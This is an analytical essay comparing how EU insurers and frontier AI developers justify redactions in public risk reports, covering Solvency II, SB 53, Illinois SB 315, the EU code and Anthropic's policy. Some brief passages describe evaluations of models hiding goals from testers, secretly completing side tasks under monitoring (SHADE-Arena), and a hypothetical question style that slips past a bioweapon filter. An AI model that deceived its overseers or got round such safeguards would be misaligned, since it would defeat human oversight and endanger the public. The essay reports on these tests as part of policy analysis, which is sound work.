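# Grounds for withholding information from public risk reports in insurance and frontier AI

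## Public risk reports and what it means to withhold from them

In a public risk report, a company tells outsiders what risks it faces or creates and what it does about them. Insurers in the European Union must publish one every year. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have started to publish something similar, partly by choice and partly because lawmakers now ask for it. No report of either kind contains everything the company knows. A company's ground for withholding is the reason it gives for leaving out something the report would otherwise contain.

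Suppose a property insurer buys protection against large storms from a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) and promises to keep the terms secret. The insurer has to describe in its public report how it limits its risks. So it describes the contract but leaves out the size of loss at which the protection stops, and it tells readers that it has left something out and why.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, is a real example from AI. In it, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 makes too many slips, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, to hide a goal from its testers across many monitored interactions. Anthropic adds that only extensive training for reliability could have changed this, and that no such training took place. In a footnote between the claim about slips and the claim about training, Anthropic states that some content was removed "for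 intellectual property protection". A reader can guess, but not confirm, that the missing text concerns how Anthropic trains its models.

### What an insurer's report contains

The insurer's document is called the Solvency and Financial Condition Report, or SFCR. It comes from Solvency II, the EU's rules on how much capital insurers must hold and what they must disclose. Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024), a law firm's guide to those rules, sorts the compulsory contents into five categories:

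- the business and its performance
- the system of governance
- the risk profile, with exposure, concentration, mitigation and sensitivity set out separately for each category of risk
- the methods for valuing assets and liabilities
- the management of capital, including the amount that the rules require the insurer to hold

The storm contract falls under mitigation, which is why its absence would count for something.

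These reports can be short. The *Solvency and Financial Condition Report* (2026) of Stadhold Insurances, a Luxembourg company, reaches its appendix of data tables on page 25. Insurers do not choose the headings. The PRA Rulebook, which holds the British version of the same template, fixes them down to subsections such as "B.7 Outsourcing" and "C.2 Market risk", and Stadhold's contents page follows the same lettered scheme. Because the template is fixed, a reader who finds nothing under a heading knows where information is missing.

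An insurer's supervisor, the public authority that oversees it, sees more than the public does. According to Insurer Brain, an online reference on insurance, the insurer also sends the supervisor a confidential Regular Supervisory Report. EU rules link the structure of this report to that of the public one. A paper on insurers' reporting carried by the legal site Diritto Bancario questions that link because supervisors tend to concentrate on matters such as governance that other readers may not care about. In France, an insurer may leave confidential information out of its SFCR only with the prior agreement of the ACPR, the national supervisor. Information withheld from the public report is therefore kept from rivals, journalists and policyholders, but the supervisor can still obtain it and has the power to intervene.

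### What AI developers publish

AI developers publish three main kinds of safety document, and the names are easy to mix up.

A safety framework sets out in advance which dangers a developer will look for and what safeguards it intends to apply. Anthropic first issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In announcing the third version, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such documents.

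A system card accompanies a model's release and reports the tests the developer ran on it beforehand. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish them. Anthropic's June 2026 card covers two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and does not have those safeguards.

A risk report covers the whole company. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under its policy, and the February 2026 edition covers more than a system card does. It assesses safeguards as well as models, includes models that only Anthropic's own staff can use, and gives an overall verdict for each category of risk. The verdict for sabotage by an AI model was "very low but not negligible"; for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, it was low, "with substantial uncertainty". The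 documents also refer to one another. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 raises the rating of the danger from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) from very low to low, and refers readers to the August 2026 Risk Report for the explanation. Information missing from one document may appear in another, so it is worth checking the others before objecting to an omission.

No outside template sets the headings in Anthropic's series. The first chapter on AI autonomy was called "Sabotage" in February and "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. The people who see the full text also differ from those in the insurance case. In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, a narrower document on Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, Anthropic lists these readers as an internal team that stress-tests its claims, its technical employees more broadly, and some external reviewers.

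### Four ways to leave something out

Omitting information from a risk report is withholding only if a rule or the reporting organization's own commitment called for its inclusion. The SFCR has no heading for the home addresses of storm policyholders, so an insurer that omits them withholds nothing. The line is harder to draw with AI because the developer largely decides where it falls. The February Risk Report covers four categories of catastrophic risk, which do not include cyberattack, though Anthropic acknowledges that other risks matter too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August edition, the blogger thezvi called it odd to exclude cyber risks from the core threats "even now". He has a point, because a narrow scope can keep as much from the public as redaction can, and the developer doesn't have to give a reason for it. But this is an objection to the framework's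 scope rather than to withholding from the report.

Withholding begins with summary, a milder form of omission. The insurer might write that its storm protection reaches a level the board considers adequate, and give no figure. Anthropic similarly summarised a check of whether any of its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. It had an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, score each task from 0 to 100, and reported that none scored above 18, "excluding a small minority" on which the scoring failed to run. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, gives the size of that minority as 4%, a figure Anthropic had shared with METR privately. METR also learned that Anthropic had done a basic human check of the unscored tasks, which METR found substantially reassuring but which the public report had left out.

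A list of categories can also be informative while leaving out specifics. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's sources of training data as web crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotation and synthetic generation, but does not identify any licensors.

Redaction removes a passage from a fuller version of a document, and an honest redaction shows that something has been removed. The footnote about intellectual property does this, as does the line "[Appendix redacted]" in the February contents list, which omits even the appendix's title. Article 53 of Solvency II, reproduced in EIOPA's *Report on solvency and financial condition*, permits insurers to leave some information out of the SFCR, but they must state in the SFCR that they have done so and give their reasons.

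A company that redacts material could usually have summarised it instead. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic removed one incident entirely from its August report, and also published a review of the report, written by a Claude model, that objected to the removal. The review said that the incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment and that Anthropic could have included an abstracted version. The objection is a good one, despite its unusual source, because a reason for removing the details of an incident is seldom a reason for omitting what kind of incident it was.

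Silent omission leaves no mark, so a reader needs some second source to discover it. Anthropic had reported how well Claude Opus 4.6 did on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task while appearing to do its assigned work. In private correspondence METR learned that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR came away slightly less worried about the model and slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. (If Anthropic found the fault only after publishing, it owed readers a correction and had withheld nothing on the day.)

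Readers' trust in a report depends largely on this last category being nearly empty. Thezvi came away from the August edition with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic, provided "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot verify that from the report alone. Setting rules in advance about what goes in would help, because readers could then compare the report with the rules. Anthropic has promised something similar for its findings on model behaviour, namely a regular process with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it".

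### Who would be hurt by publication

Grounds for withholding information can be sorted fairly well by who would suffer if it were disclosed. Harm from competitors and the loss of a trade secret fall on the firm. A broken promise of secrecy harms the partner who relied on it, like the reinsurer in the storm example, or a customer whose affairs the firm agreed to keep private. The risk of a run is harder to classify because it can harm both the firm and its customers. If bad news leads holders of life policies to cash them in early, each partly because others are leaving, the firm suffers first and the customers who stay may suffer later. Misuse of the information can harm strangers. If a published detail helps someone build a weapon with an AI model, the victims may never have dealt with the developer.

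Solvency II Article 53 recognises two grounds for withholding information: undue advantage to competitors, and duties of secrecy to policyholders and other counterparties. These grounds protect the firm, its customers and its partners. Neither covers harm to the wider public, presumably because few people could do much damage with an insurer's accounts. The reasons Anthropic gives for redacting its Risk Reports are legal compliance, intellectual property protection, public safety and privacy. Public safety has no counterpart in Article 53. Legal compliance could protect the firm, its counterparties or the public, depending on the law in question.

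Withholding information to protect strangers differs from withholding it to protect the firm in who can waive the protection. A firm can choose to publish its own secrets and bear the loss, and a reinsurer can release an insurer from its promise of confidentiality, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a weapon might kill.

Anthropic also treats the commercial and misuse reasons differently when weighing them against the public benefit of disclosure. In the notice at the front of the Sabotage Risk Report, it says it removes sensitive business information when publication would reveal it "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit", but it attaches no such condition to the misuse reason. The notice in the pilot version of the report, by Anthropic (2025), treats the two reasons in the same way. The difference makes some sense, because a firm that withholds information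 to guard its profits gains while the reader loses, whereas withholding information that attackers could use helps protect readers. But readers also need to know whether the safeguards work, and the redacted passage may be the one that would show this, so the public's interest in withholding it still has to be weighed against its interest in disclosure.

Anthropic has also loosened the wording of its misuse reason for withholding text. In February 2026, the reason covered text that would "directly" increase the risk of misuse. The April report on its Mythos Preview model omitted "directly". Anthropic may not have intended to change the meaning, but read literally, the later version covers much more.

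Claims that disclosure would endanger the public also need care because they make a firm sound disinterested, even when it would lose money by publishing the same passage. METR read all five redacted passages in the Sabotage Risk Report. Anthropic had labelled one as a matter of public safety, but METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate, a label that also covers the firm's own defences. Of the four labelled as intellectual property, one contained none, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Its corrections to the labels were small, but only someone who had seen the redacted text could have made them.

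### Testing a ground by its premises

"We promised to keep it secret" sounds like one claim. Used as a reason for leaving the limit of the storm protection out of an SFCR, it contains at least four:

1. The insurer really did bind itself to secrecy.
2. The promise covers this figure, and not merely the price of the contract.
3. Publication would harm the reinsurer, or the reinsurer has at least declined to release the insurer from its promise.
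4. No milder form of disclosure, such as a range, would keep the promise and still tell readers something.

If any of these premises is false, the ground fails or covers less. Writing out the premises makes it possible to compare the two industries by checking whether each premise was true of insurers and, separately, whether it is true of AI developers. This avoids arguing about whether AI companies are "like" insurers in general. The fourth premise needs particular attention because a ground can be a good reason to summarise information but a poor reason to delete it.

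Being unable to check a premise also does not show that it is false. An AI developer may have made exactly the same promise as the insurer, but an insurance supervisor can ask to see the insurer's contract, while the developer's readers may have only the developer's word. That is a reason to want a better way to check the developer's premise.

Legal recognition of a ground for withholding does not prove that the harm it guards against has occurred. Solvency II lets insurers withhold information that could help competitors, which shows that lawmakers found the danger plausible, but not that any insurer has lost business because a rival read its SFCR. A ground may also still apply to AI when one of its premises fails there, if something specific to AI can replace that premise. For example, a developer without policyholders cannot face a policyholder run, but it does have customers and investors,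 and whether they could leave in the same way is a question of fact.

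## What the rules allow firms to leave out

The first paragraph of Solvency II Article 53 requires supervisors to let an insurer withhold information if disclosing it would give competitors a "significant undue advantage", or if the insurer owes a duty of secrecy to policyholders or other counterparties. This is based on the text that EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, keeps online.

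The two grounds call for different kinds of proof. An insurer that relies on competition has to predict what rivals would do with the information, and their gain must be both large and unfair. An insurer that relies on secrecy only has to show that the duty exists. Of the four premises behind "we promised to keep it secret", Solvency II Article 53 needs just two: that the insurer bound itself, and that the promise covers the figure in question. It doesn't require any harm to the reinsurer, and it doesn't ask whether the insurer could have published a range instead. (A strict supervisor could still insist on the range, by accepting that the exact figure is confidential and denying that its rough size is.)

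The paragraph also does not make the reader's interest a factor. Because its wording is "shall permit", a supervisor who finds that a ground applies must let the firm withhold the information, however useful it would be to policyholders. The supervisor can use judgement only in deciding whether the ground applies.

The second paragraph requires the insurer to declare the gap and give reasons. The insurer need not describe the missing item, though the fixed headings usually give readers some idea of what it was. The third paragraph allows an insurer to refer to a document it has published under another law instead of repeating the information, provided that document is equivalent in nature and scope to the information required. A thin passage in an SFCR may therefore look like withholding when the information is only published elsewhere.

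Under the fourth paragraph, neither ground applies to the information on capital management covered by Article 51(1)(e), which includes the capital requirement. An insurer can't withhold this information even if competitors would profit from it or the insurer has promised in a contract to keep it secret.

### Getting permission and losing it

Under Ireland's version of these rules, an insurer seeking permission to withhold information must apply to the Central Bank of Ireland in writing "with relevant documentation", according to the legal database Better Regulation's copy of the Irish text, *Regulation 55 Report on solvency and financial condition*. The Bank must waive the requirement to publish if, and only if, it is satisfied that one of the two grounds applies.

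For the storm contract, the relevant documentation would presumably be the contract itself. The Bank could read the secrecy clause and see whether it covers the limit of the protection or only the price. So before publication, the insurer has to justify the omission to the Bank, which can see the omitted information.

Under Article 299 of the delegated regulation, the EU law that fills in the detail of Solvency II, permission to withhold information lasts only as long as the reason for it. The text in EIOPA's online rulebook also requires the insurer to notify the supervisor as soon as that reason ends. If the secrecy clause in the storm contract expires in June, the permission ends then too.

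This rule is sensible, but its weakness is that the insurer is often the only party that knows the reason for withholding has gone. A supervisor who hears nothing has little cause to look again. Article 299 also does not require insurers to fill the gap in earlier reports. An insurer might lose its permission in June and never publish the old figure, because by its next report it has a new contract with a new limit.

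### How often supervisors agree

There seem to be no published figures on how often supervisors grant or refuse insurers permission to withhold information. Article 52 of Solvency II lists statistics that supervisors must supply to EIOPA. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which revises Solvency II, adds to that list counts of insurers that use simplifications and of those that benefit from lighter rules in proportion to their risks. It does not add a count of insurers that withhold information.

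An outsider could in principle count the insurers with permission to withhold information, since each has to declare it. But the reports are scattered. Lowet (2025), in *Waiting for the European Single Access Point*, complains that a reader has to go through the websites of more than 2,000 insurers and reinsurers one at a time, except in Ireland, where the central bank keeps a repository. An EU-wide portal will not hold the reports until January 2030. Even a complete count would miss refused applications, because an insurer whose application fails simply publishes the information.

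Nobody outside the supervisory authorities can tell whether requiring permission to withhold information is a real check on insurers or a formality. A low number of permissions could mean either that supervisors are strict or that insurers seldom apply, because they can withhold the details by writing a vague sentence, which needs no permission.

### What changes in January 2027

The directive applies from 30 January 2027, and Lowet expects the first reports in the new form in the second quarter of 2028. In Solvency II Article 53, the directive keeps the two grounds for withholding information and the requirements to get permission and publish a statement. It changes only the fourth paragraph, which now protects much more information from being withheld.

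Under the revised Article 51, the SFCR has two parts, one for policyholders and a longer one for market professionals. The new fourth paragraph rules out withholding for:

- the brief description of capital management and risk profile in the policyholders' part
- the fuller description of both in the professionals' part
- the indication of whether the insurer has a material exposure to climate change risks and, where relevant, whether it has taken any action

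The fuller description must cover the insurer's available capital (its "own funds") and the two amounts of capital it is supposed to have: the Solvency Capital Requirement and a lower floor, the Minimum Capital Requirement. If the insurer calculates its Solvency Capital Requirement with its own model, it must explain the main differences from the standard formula. It must also report the size of any shortfall against the floor, and of any significant shortfall against the higher requirement, even if it has since made up the difference.

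Adding risk profile to the information that supervisors cannot let insurers withhold could affect the storm contract, which SFCRs have until now covered under that heading. An insurer that currently has permission to withhold the limit of its protection may no longer be able to get that permission from its supervisor.

Even then, the figure may not appear. The revised article requires a "description" of the risk profile, and its list of minimum contents doesn't mention mitigation. An insurer could call its protection adequate, give no number, and argue that it has described its risk profile and withheld nothing. Whether that argument holds may depend on the more detailed headings in the delegated regulation, which is also changing. The European Actuary's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025) mentions a new Article 297a on sustainability disclosures. Widening the core removes one way of leaving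 the figure out, but it probably makes vague description more attractive.

The same directive also allows some insurers to publish shorter reports. Insurers that qualify as small and non-complex may publish only figures in the professionals' part, provided they produce a full report every three years. Captives, which insure the risks of their own corporate group, can omit the policyholders' part if they meet certain conditions. Readers get less information in both cases, but this is not withholding, because the rules no longer require the missing text.

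### Redaction under American state laws

In California, a developer doesn't have to ask anyone before it redacts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and, with each new or substantially modified frontier model, a transparency report. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. (Catastrophic risk has a definition in the Act: roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.)

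Section 22757.12(f) allows a developer to make redactions "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law.

This list has no equivalent of the insurer's promise of secrecy to a counterparty. A developer that has promised a customer secrecy would have to argue that the information is also its own trade secret, or that a statute protects it. Privacy is not a ground either, except where a law requires it, and commercial sensitivity is not enough unless the information meets the legal test for a trade secret. The clause does list cybersecurity separately from public safety, so a developer's labels could make the distinction that METR found missing from one of Anthropic's.

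California also requires more explanation of an omission than Solvency II does. An insurer need only give its reasons, while a developer must describe both the "character and justification" of a redaction, though only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This limit is reasonable where even naming a weakness would help an attacker. But it also means a developer can use the reason for redacting a passage as the reason for not describing the redaction, and the developer decides when to do so.

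In practice, developers may not need SB 53's redaction clause much. The law requires summaries, so a developer that condenses a long assessment into two paragraphs can leave out nearly everything without redacting anything or having to explain the omissions.

The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the clause doesn't oblige it to show that text to anyone. California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of risk from models in internal use, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, includes the provision that exempts both from the state's public records law. An insurance supervisor can demand much more than these summaries.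 Any check on a redaction comes afterwards, and only if someone suspects that it was unnecessary. The Attorney General enforces the Act through civil penalties, and the retained text would be the obvious evidence in a dispute over the redaction.

SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The rule isn't limited to documents the Act requires, so on its face it covers a voluntary one such as Anthropic's Risk Report. A report that calls a safeguard effective while a redacted paragraph records its failure would break the rule, unless the developer could show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A report that makes no claim about the safeguard would probably comply, so the rule does little to prevent omissions beyond limiting what a developer can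 imply about the missing material.

New York's law is easy to misquote because the legislature rewrote it before it took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the amended law applies from 1 January 2027. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one.

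*Guide to the RAISE Act* describes the original version of the act, which let developers redact their safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees and customers, and information that is confidential or controlled by law. New York's Attorney General and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could see the unredacted protocols on request.

That description cannot be relied on for the new article. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation. The duty to publish a transparency report also resembles California's, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These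 similarities do not establish that New York also adopted California's redaction clause. That clause gives state officials no right to the unredacted copy, so the new text should be checked to see whether New York officials have kept theirs.

Illinois followed California's redaction rules almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to describe and justify redactions, and the same five-year retention period. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. It takes effect in January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later. The law firm regards all three states'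 laws as substantially harmonised.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, although the developer can insist that the auditor read this material on the premises or take no notes. The auditor reports on compliance with the whole section, which includes the redaction clause, so an auditor could presumably object to an unnecessary redaction.

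State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer publishes the audit report with redactions and sends officials the redacted version, and a provision giving them access on request is subject to the same redactions. (Oddly, the Act also exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report in officials' possession, so its drafters seem to have thought that officials might obtain one somehow.)

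### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's rules on what firms can leave out are looser for AI developers than for insurers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, that developers of the most advanced models can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the chapter, signatories report on their risk assessments and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees them. Measure 10.2 covers what they tell the public.

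Signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and of their Model Reports, the code's equivalent of a risk report. They may remove material if publishing it would make their safety or security measures less effective, or to protect "sensitive commercial information". The commercial ground is wider than any in the other rules. It has no threshold of harm like Solvency II's "significant undue advantage", and, unlike in California, the information need not be a trade secret.

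Signatories to the code publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and need not publish a Model Report for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, certain other models. Measure 10.2 does not require them to mark or explain what they have removed. A signatory that omits a test result without saying so may therefore be following the code exactly, whereas an insurer that omits a figure without saying so breaks Solvency II Article 53.

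The code is stronger on disclosure to the regulator. The AI Office can ask for a detailed description of a model's architecture, its safeguards, and the tests the developer ran, including their results. The developer must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. This is the closest any of the AI rules come to the insurance arrangement, in which an authority can read what the public can't. However, the AI Office needs staff to read the documentation. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff.

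### Anthropic's own policy

None of these laws requires the company-wide Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets the rules for those reports. In section 3.5, Anthropic commits to trying to minimise redactions and gives four reasons for making them: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy.

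The "legal compliance" heading covers export controls and national security restrictions, but also "contractual obligations with third parties", which is the same as the insurer's second ground. A company can choose which promises of secrecy to make but not whether export controls apply to it, and a reader who sees only "legal compliance" next to a gap can't tell which kind of obligation caused it. The intellectual property heading is similarly broad. It includes trade secrets, details of models and training methods, and "other confidential business information", so it covers most of a company's business.

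Anthropic adds that its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, so the four are only examples. Solvency II, California, Illinois and the EU code each have a closed list, so a firm must publish a passage if its reason for leaving it out isn't listed. Fear of bad press isn't among Anthropic's four reasons, but the list doesn't exclude it either. Anthropic does limit itself by aiming to redact as little as possible and committing to disclose that each redaction exists. That commitment has no exceptions, which makes it firmer than California's. Its commitment to explain redactions is weaker. Anthropic aims to give a brief justification, but warns that in many cases it will be "very high-level".

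Anthropic gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest of its regular-clearance staff. When it commissions an external review, the reviewers get a version with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights.

Unlike insurers, which cannot amend Solvency II, Anthropic can also rewrite all of these rules. Its board must approve changes in consultation with a trust that has a role in the company's governance, and Anthropic must publish them by the day they take effect. Version 3.4 of the rules was the fourth revision since version 3.0 in February 2026.

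### The rules compared

| | Solvency II | California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice, Measure 10.2 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounds listed** | Significant undue advantage to competitors; duty of secrecy to policyholders or counterparties | Trade secrets; developer's cybersecurity; public safety; US national security; compliance with federal or state law | Effectiveness of safety and security measures; sensitive commercial information | Legal compliance, including contracts; intellectual property; public safety; privacy; list not exhaustive |
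| **Who decides** | Supervisor, before publication | Developer | Developer | Anthropic |
| **What must stand in place of the missing text** | A statement that the insurer has withheld something, with reasons | Character and justification of the redaction, as far as the ground allows | Nothing | Notice of each redaction; a brief reason if possible |
| **What a firm can never withhold** | Capital information; from 2027 also risk profile and climate exposure | Nothing specified | High-level results and safeguards, where publication is necessary | Nothing specified |
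| **When permission ends** | When the reason ends | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| **Who keeps the full version** | Insurer; the supervisor can obtain it | Developer, for five years; in Illinois auditors can read it from 2028 | Developer, for ten years after release; the AI Office can ask for the documentation | Anthropic, with at least 200 employees given access; external reviewers when it commissions a review |

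The same omission can require different disclosures under the rules in the table. Suppose a developer finds that a certain style of question gets past the filter that stops its model from helping with biological weapons. The developer has partly fixed the fault, and it deletes the paragraph about it from its report. In California, public safety would be a good ground for the deletion, but the developer would have to write something like "details of a weakness in a safeguard, removed for public safety", unless even that would reveal too much. Under the EU code, it could delete the paragraph without saying so, as long as the report kept a high-level description of its safeguards. Under its own policy, Anthropic would have to show that it had redacted something, and might add only the words "public safety".

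A year later the developer finishes the repair, and publishing the paragraph is no longer dangerous. No AI rule in the table requires the developer to restore it, or even to tell anyone that the reason for withholding it has lapsed. Article 299 would at least require an insurer to report the change. AI developers could easily adopt such a rule, and it would suit them better than it suits insurers, because a weakness in a safeguard often has a natural end date, which a company's competitive position usually lacks.

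Solvency II would allow the developer to remove the paragraph only if competitors stood to gain from it or the developer had promised somebody secrecy. Its list of grounds includes neither public safety nor the risk of a run. The second omission is more surprising, since insurers can plausibly suffer runs. Lawmakers even made disclosure of the most alarming facts compulsory. Under the revised text, an insurer must disclose a breach of its minimum capital and can't obtain permission to withhold it. None of the AI rules lists the risk of a run either, although Anthropic's open-ended list would leave room for it.

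### Asking first and deciding alone

The row on who decides shows the sharpest contrast, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. An insurance supervisor is required to approve an omission whenever a ground applies, and without figures on refusals nobody can show that supervisors reject many applications. The developer's freedom is also limited, because it risks a penalty in California for an unnecessary redaction and will have an auditor in Illinois.

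However often supervisors refuse, asking first still means that the insurer has to justify withholding information to someone who can check its grounds. An insurer tempted to stretch "significant undue advantage" to cover an awkward figure knows that its supervisor will see the figure. A developer explains its redactions to the public, who can't see what was removed, and it may never have to explain them to anyone else.

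There are good reasons to let developers decide what to redact without approval in advance. Insurers publish once a year on a fixed timetable, so their supervisors have time to consider applications. A developer in California must publish its transparency report before or at the moment of release, and an official who had to approve each redaction could delay the report, the release or both. Judging whether a paragraph would help someone build a weapon also takes expertise that a state emergency office may not have. These reasons are weaker against requiring developers to give an authority the full text on the day of publication, which would delay nothing and would let someone check the developer's explanation for each redaction.

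### Whether any AI rule has a protected core

Insurance rules bar firms from withholding certain information on any ground. For frontier AI, California and Illinois come close to this by listing what a transparency report must contain, including the results of risk assessments. But each state's redaction clause applies to the whole report, so a developer with a strong enough reason could redact even those results.

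Anthropic's policy also openly allows heavy redaction. It defines a report as "significantly redacted" when readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. If such a report covers models above a certain capability level, Anthropic must obtain an external review.

Only Measure 10.2 of the EU code seems to set a core of information that developers can't leave out. When a signatory publishes a summary of a Model Report, the summary "will include" high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards in place. This most naturally means that a developer can trim these descriptions but can't delete them. The measure protects much less than the insurance core does, because it applies only where publication is necessary and a single sentence could count as a "high-level" description.

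One explanation for the difference is that insurers have a number that the rules can stop them from withholding. Under Solvency II, an insurer calculates its capital requirement with the standard formula or with a model, in which case it must explain how the model differs from the formula. AI developers have no shared formula for measuring a model's tendency to deceive its testers.

That is true, but it doesn't rule out a core. From 2027 the insurance core will include one item that isn't a number, which is whether an insurer has a material exposure to climate change. AI developers could also answer some yes-or-no questions. Anthropic has already committed to discussing in its Risk Reports whether it believes its models have crossed certain thresholds of dangerous capability. A rule that developers may never redact the answer would reveal little about trade secrets, and a bare yes or no seems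 unlikely to help an attacker much.

Such an answer would be less reliable than an insurer's capital figure, because Anthropic both writes the thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Protecting the answer from redaction would ensure that readers see it, but they would still be relying on the developer's judgement.

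## Harm from competitors reading the report

An insurer that withholds a figure on competitive grounds is predicting that, if it published the figure, rivals would read it and gain some of the insurer's business. The prediction may be wrong because rivals already know the figure or have no use for it. It also leaves out some harms. If bad news led customers to drop their cover altogether, the insurer would lose premiums that no competitor would gain. The competitive ground in Solvency II Article 53 doesn't cover that loss, because it depends only on what competitors would gain.

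The competitors' gain has to be both "significant" and "undue". EIOPA's published text of the article defines neither word, so insurers and supervisors have to go by the ordinary meanings.

### What makes an advantage significant and undue

"Significant" sets a minimum size for the competitor's gain. Suppose a motor insurer sets its prices using crash rates for each age group, which it worked out from twenty years of its own claims. A rival with those rates could undercut the insurer on the drivers who are cheapest to cover. The rival's gain would be significant if those drivers brought in a third of the insurer's premiums, but not if they held only two hundred of its million policies, even though publication would be just as unfair.

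"Undue" concerns how the rival comes by its gain. In the motor example, the rival gets for nothing what the insurer paid to learn. Compare the solvency ratio, which is an insurer's available capital divided by the capital the rules require. An insurer at 110% may lose a lot of business to a competitor at 200%, because brokers will steer their clients to the stronger company. But those clients leave because they have learned something true about whether the insurer can pay their claims, and telling them that is the purpose of the report. The competitor's advantage is significant without being undue. (The law doesn't leave this case to argument anyway, since it bars insurers from withholding capital information.)

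A planned market exit is a harder case. Suppose an insurer intends to stop selling home insurance in Portugal next spring. Rivals who read about the plan could court its brokers and hire its staff months before it was ready to leave. That advantage looks undue, because a company normally chooses when to announce its plans. But someone about to buy a policy might reasonably want to know. A supervisor could sensibly let the insurer withhold the plan for a while. Under Article 299, that permission ends when the reason for it does, which here is the day the insurer announces its exit.

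The word "undue" matters more than "significant". Bad news about a firm nearly always helps its competitors, so if a significant advantage to them were enough to justify withholding information, the firm could leave out most of the bad news that readers need.

### Why firms would otherwise disclose everything

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that, under simple assumptions, firms would publish everything even if no law required it.

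Suppose every firm has a quality somewhere between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. A firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. It can't lie, but it can stay silent. Buyers pay for each firm whatever they expect its quality to be. If all firms stayed silent, buyers would pay 50 for each, so every firm above 50 would do better by publishing its quality. Buyers would then know that the silent firms are between 0 and 50, and would pay only 25 for them. Now every firm above 25 has a reason to publish, which lowers what buyers pay for silent firms to 12.5, and so on until only a firm of quality zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

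Real firms do keep quiet, and in 1983 Robert Verrecchia offered an explanation, which is that disclosure costs something. Let the cost be *c*, for example the value of the business that rivals would take after reading the report. A firm of quality *q* that publishes ends up with *q* − *c*. Let *t* be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between publishing and silence. Silent firms then lie evenly between 0 and *t*, so buyers pay *t*/2 for each of them, and indifference means:

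*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

Firms publish if they are worth more than 2*c*, twice the cost of publishing, and otherwise stay silent. If publishing costs 10, the cut-off is 20 and buyers pay 10 for a silent firm. If it costs 30, the cut-off is 60 and they pay 30. Once the cost reaches 50, no firm publishes.

When publishing costs a firm 10, only the worst fifth of firms stay silent, so a reader can infer a good deal from silence. The reader learns much less if the cost rises to 30, because firms of quality 5 and quality 55 both stay silent and outsiders can't tell them apart. The firm at 55 stays silent even though buyers value it at only 30, because publishing would leave it with 25.

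An insurer must publish an SFCR, so it can't stay silent. But if it has a valid competitive ground for withholding information, it can choose whether to rely on that ground, and the same reasoning applies to that choice.

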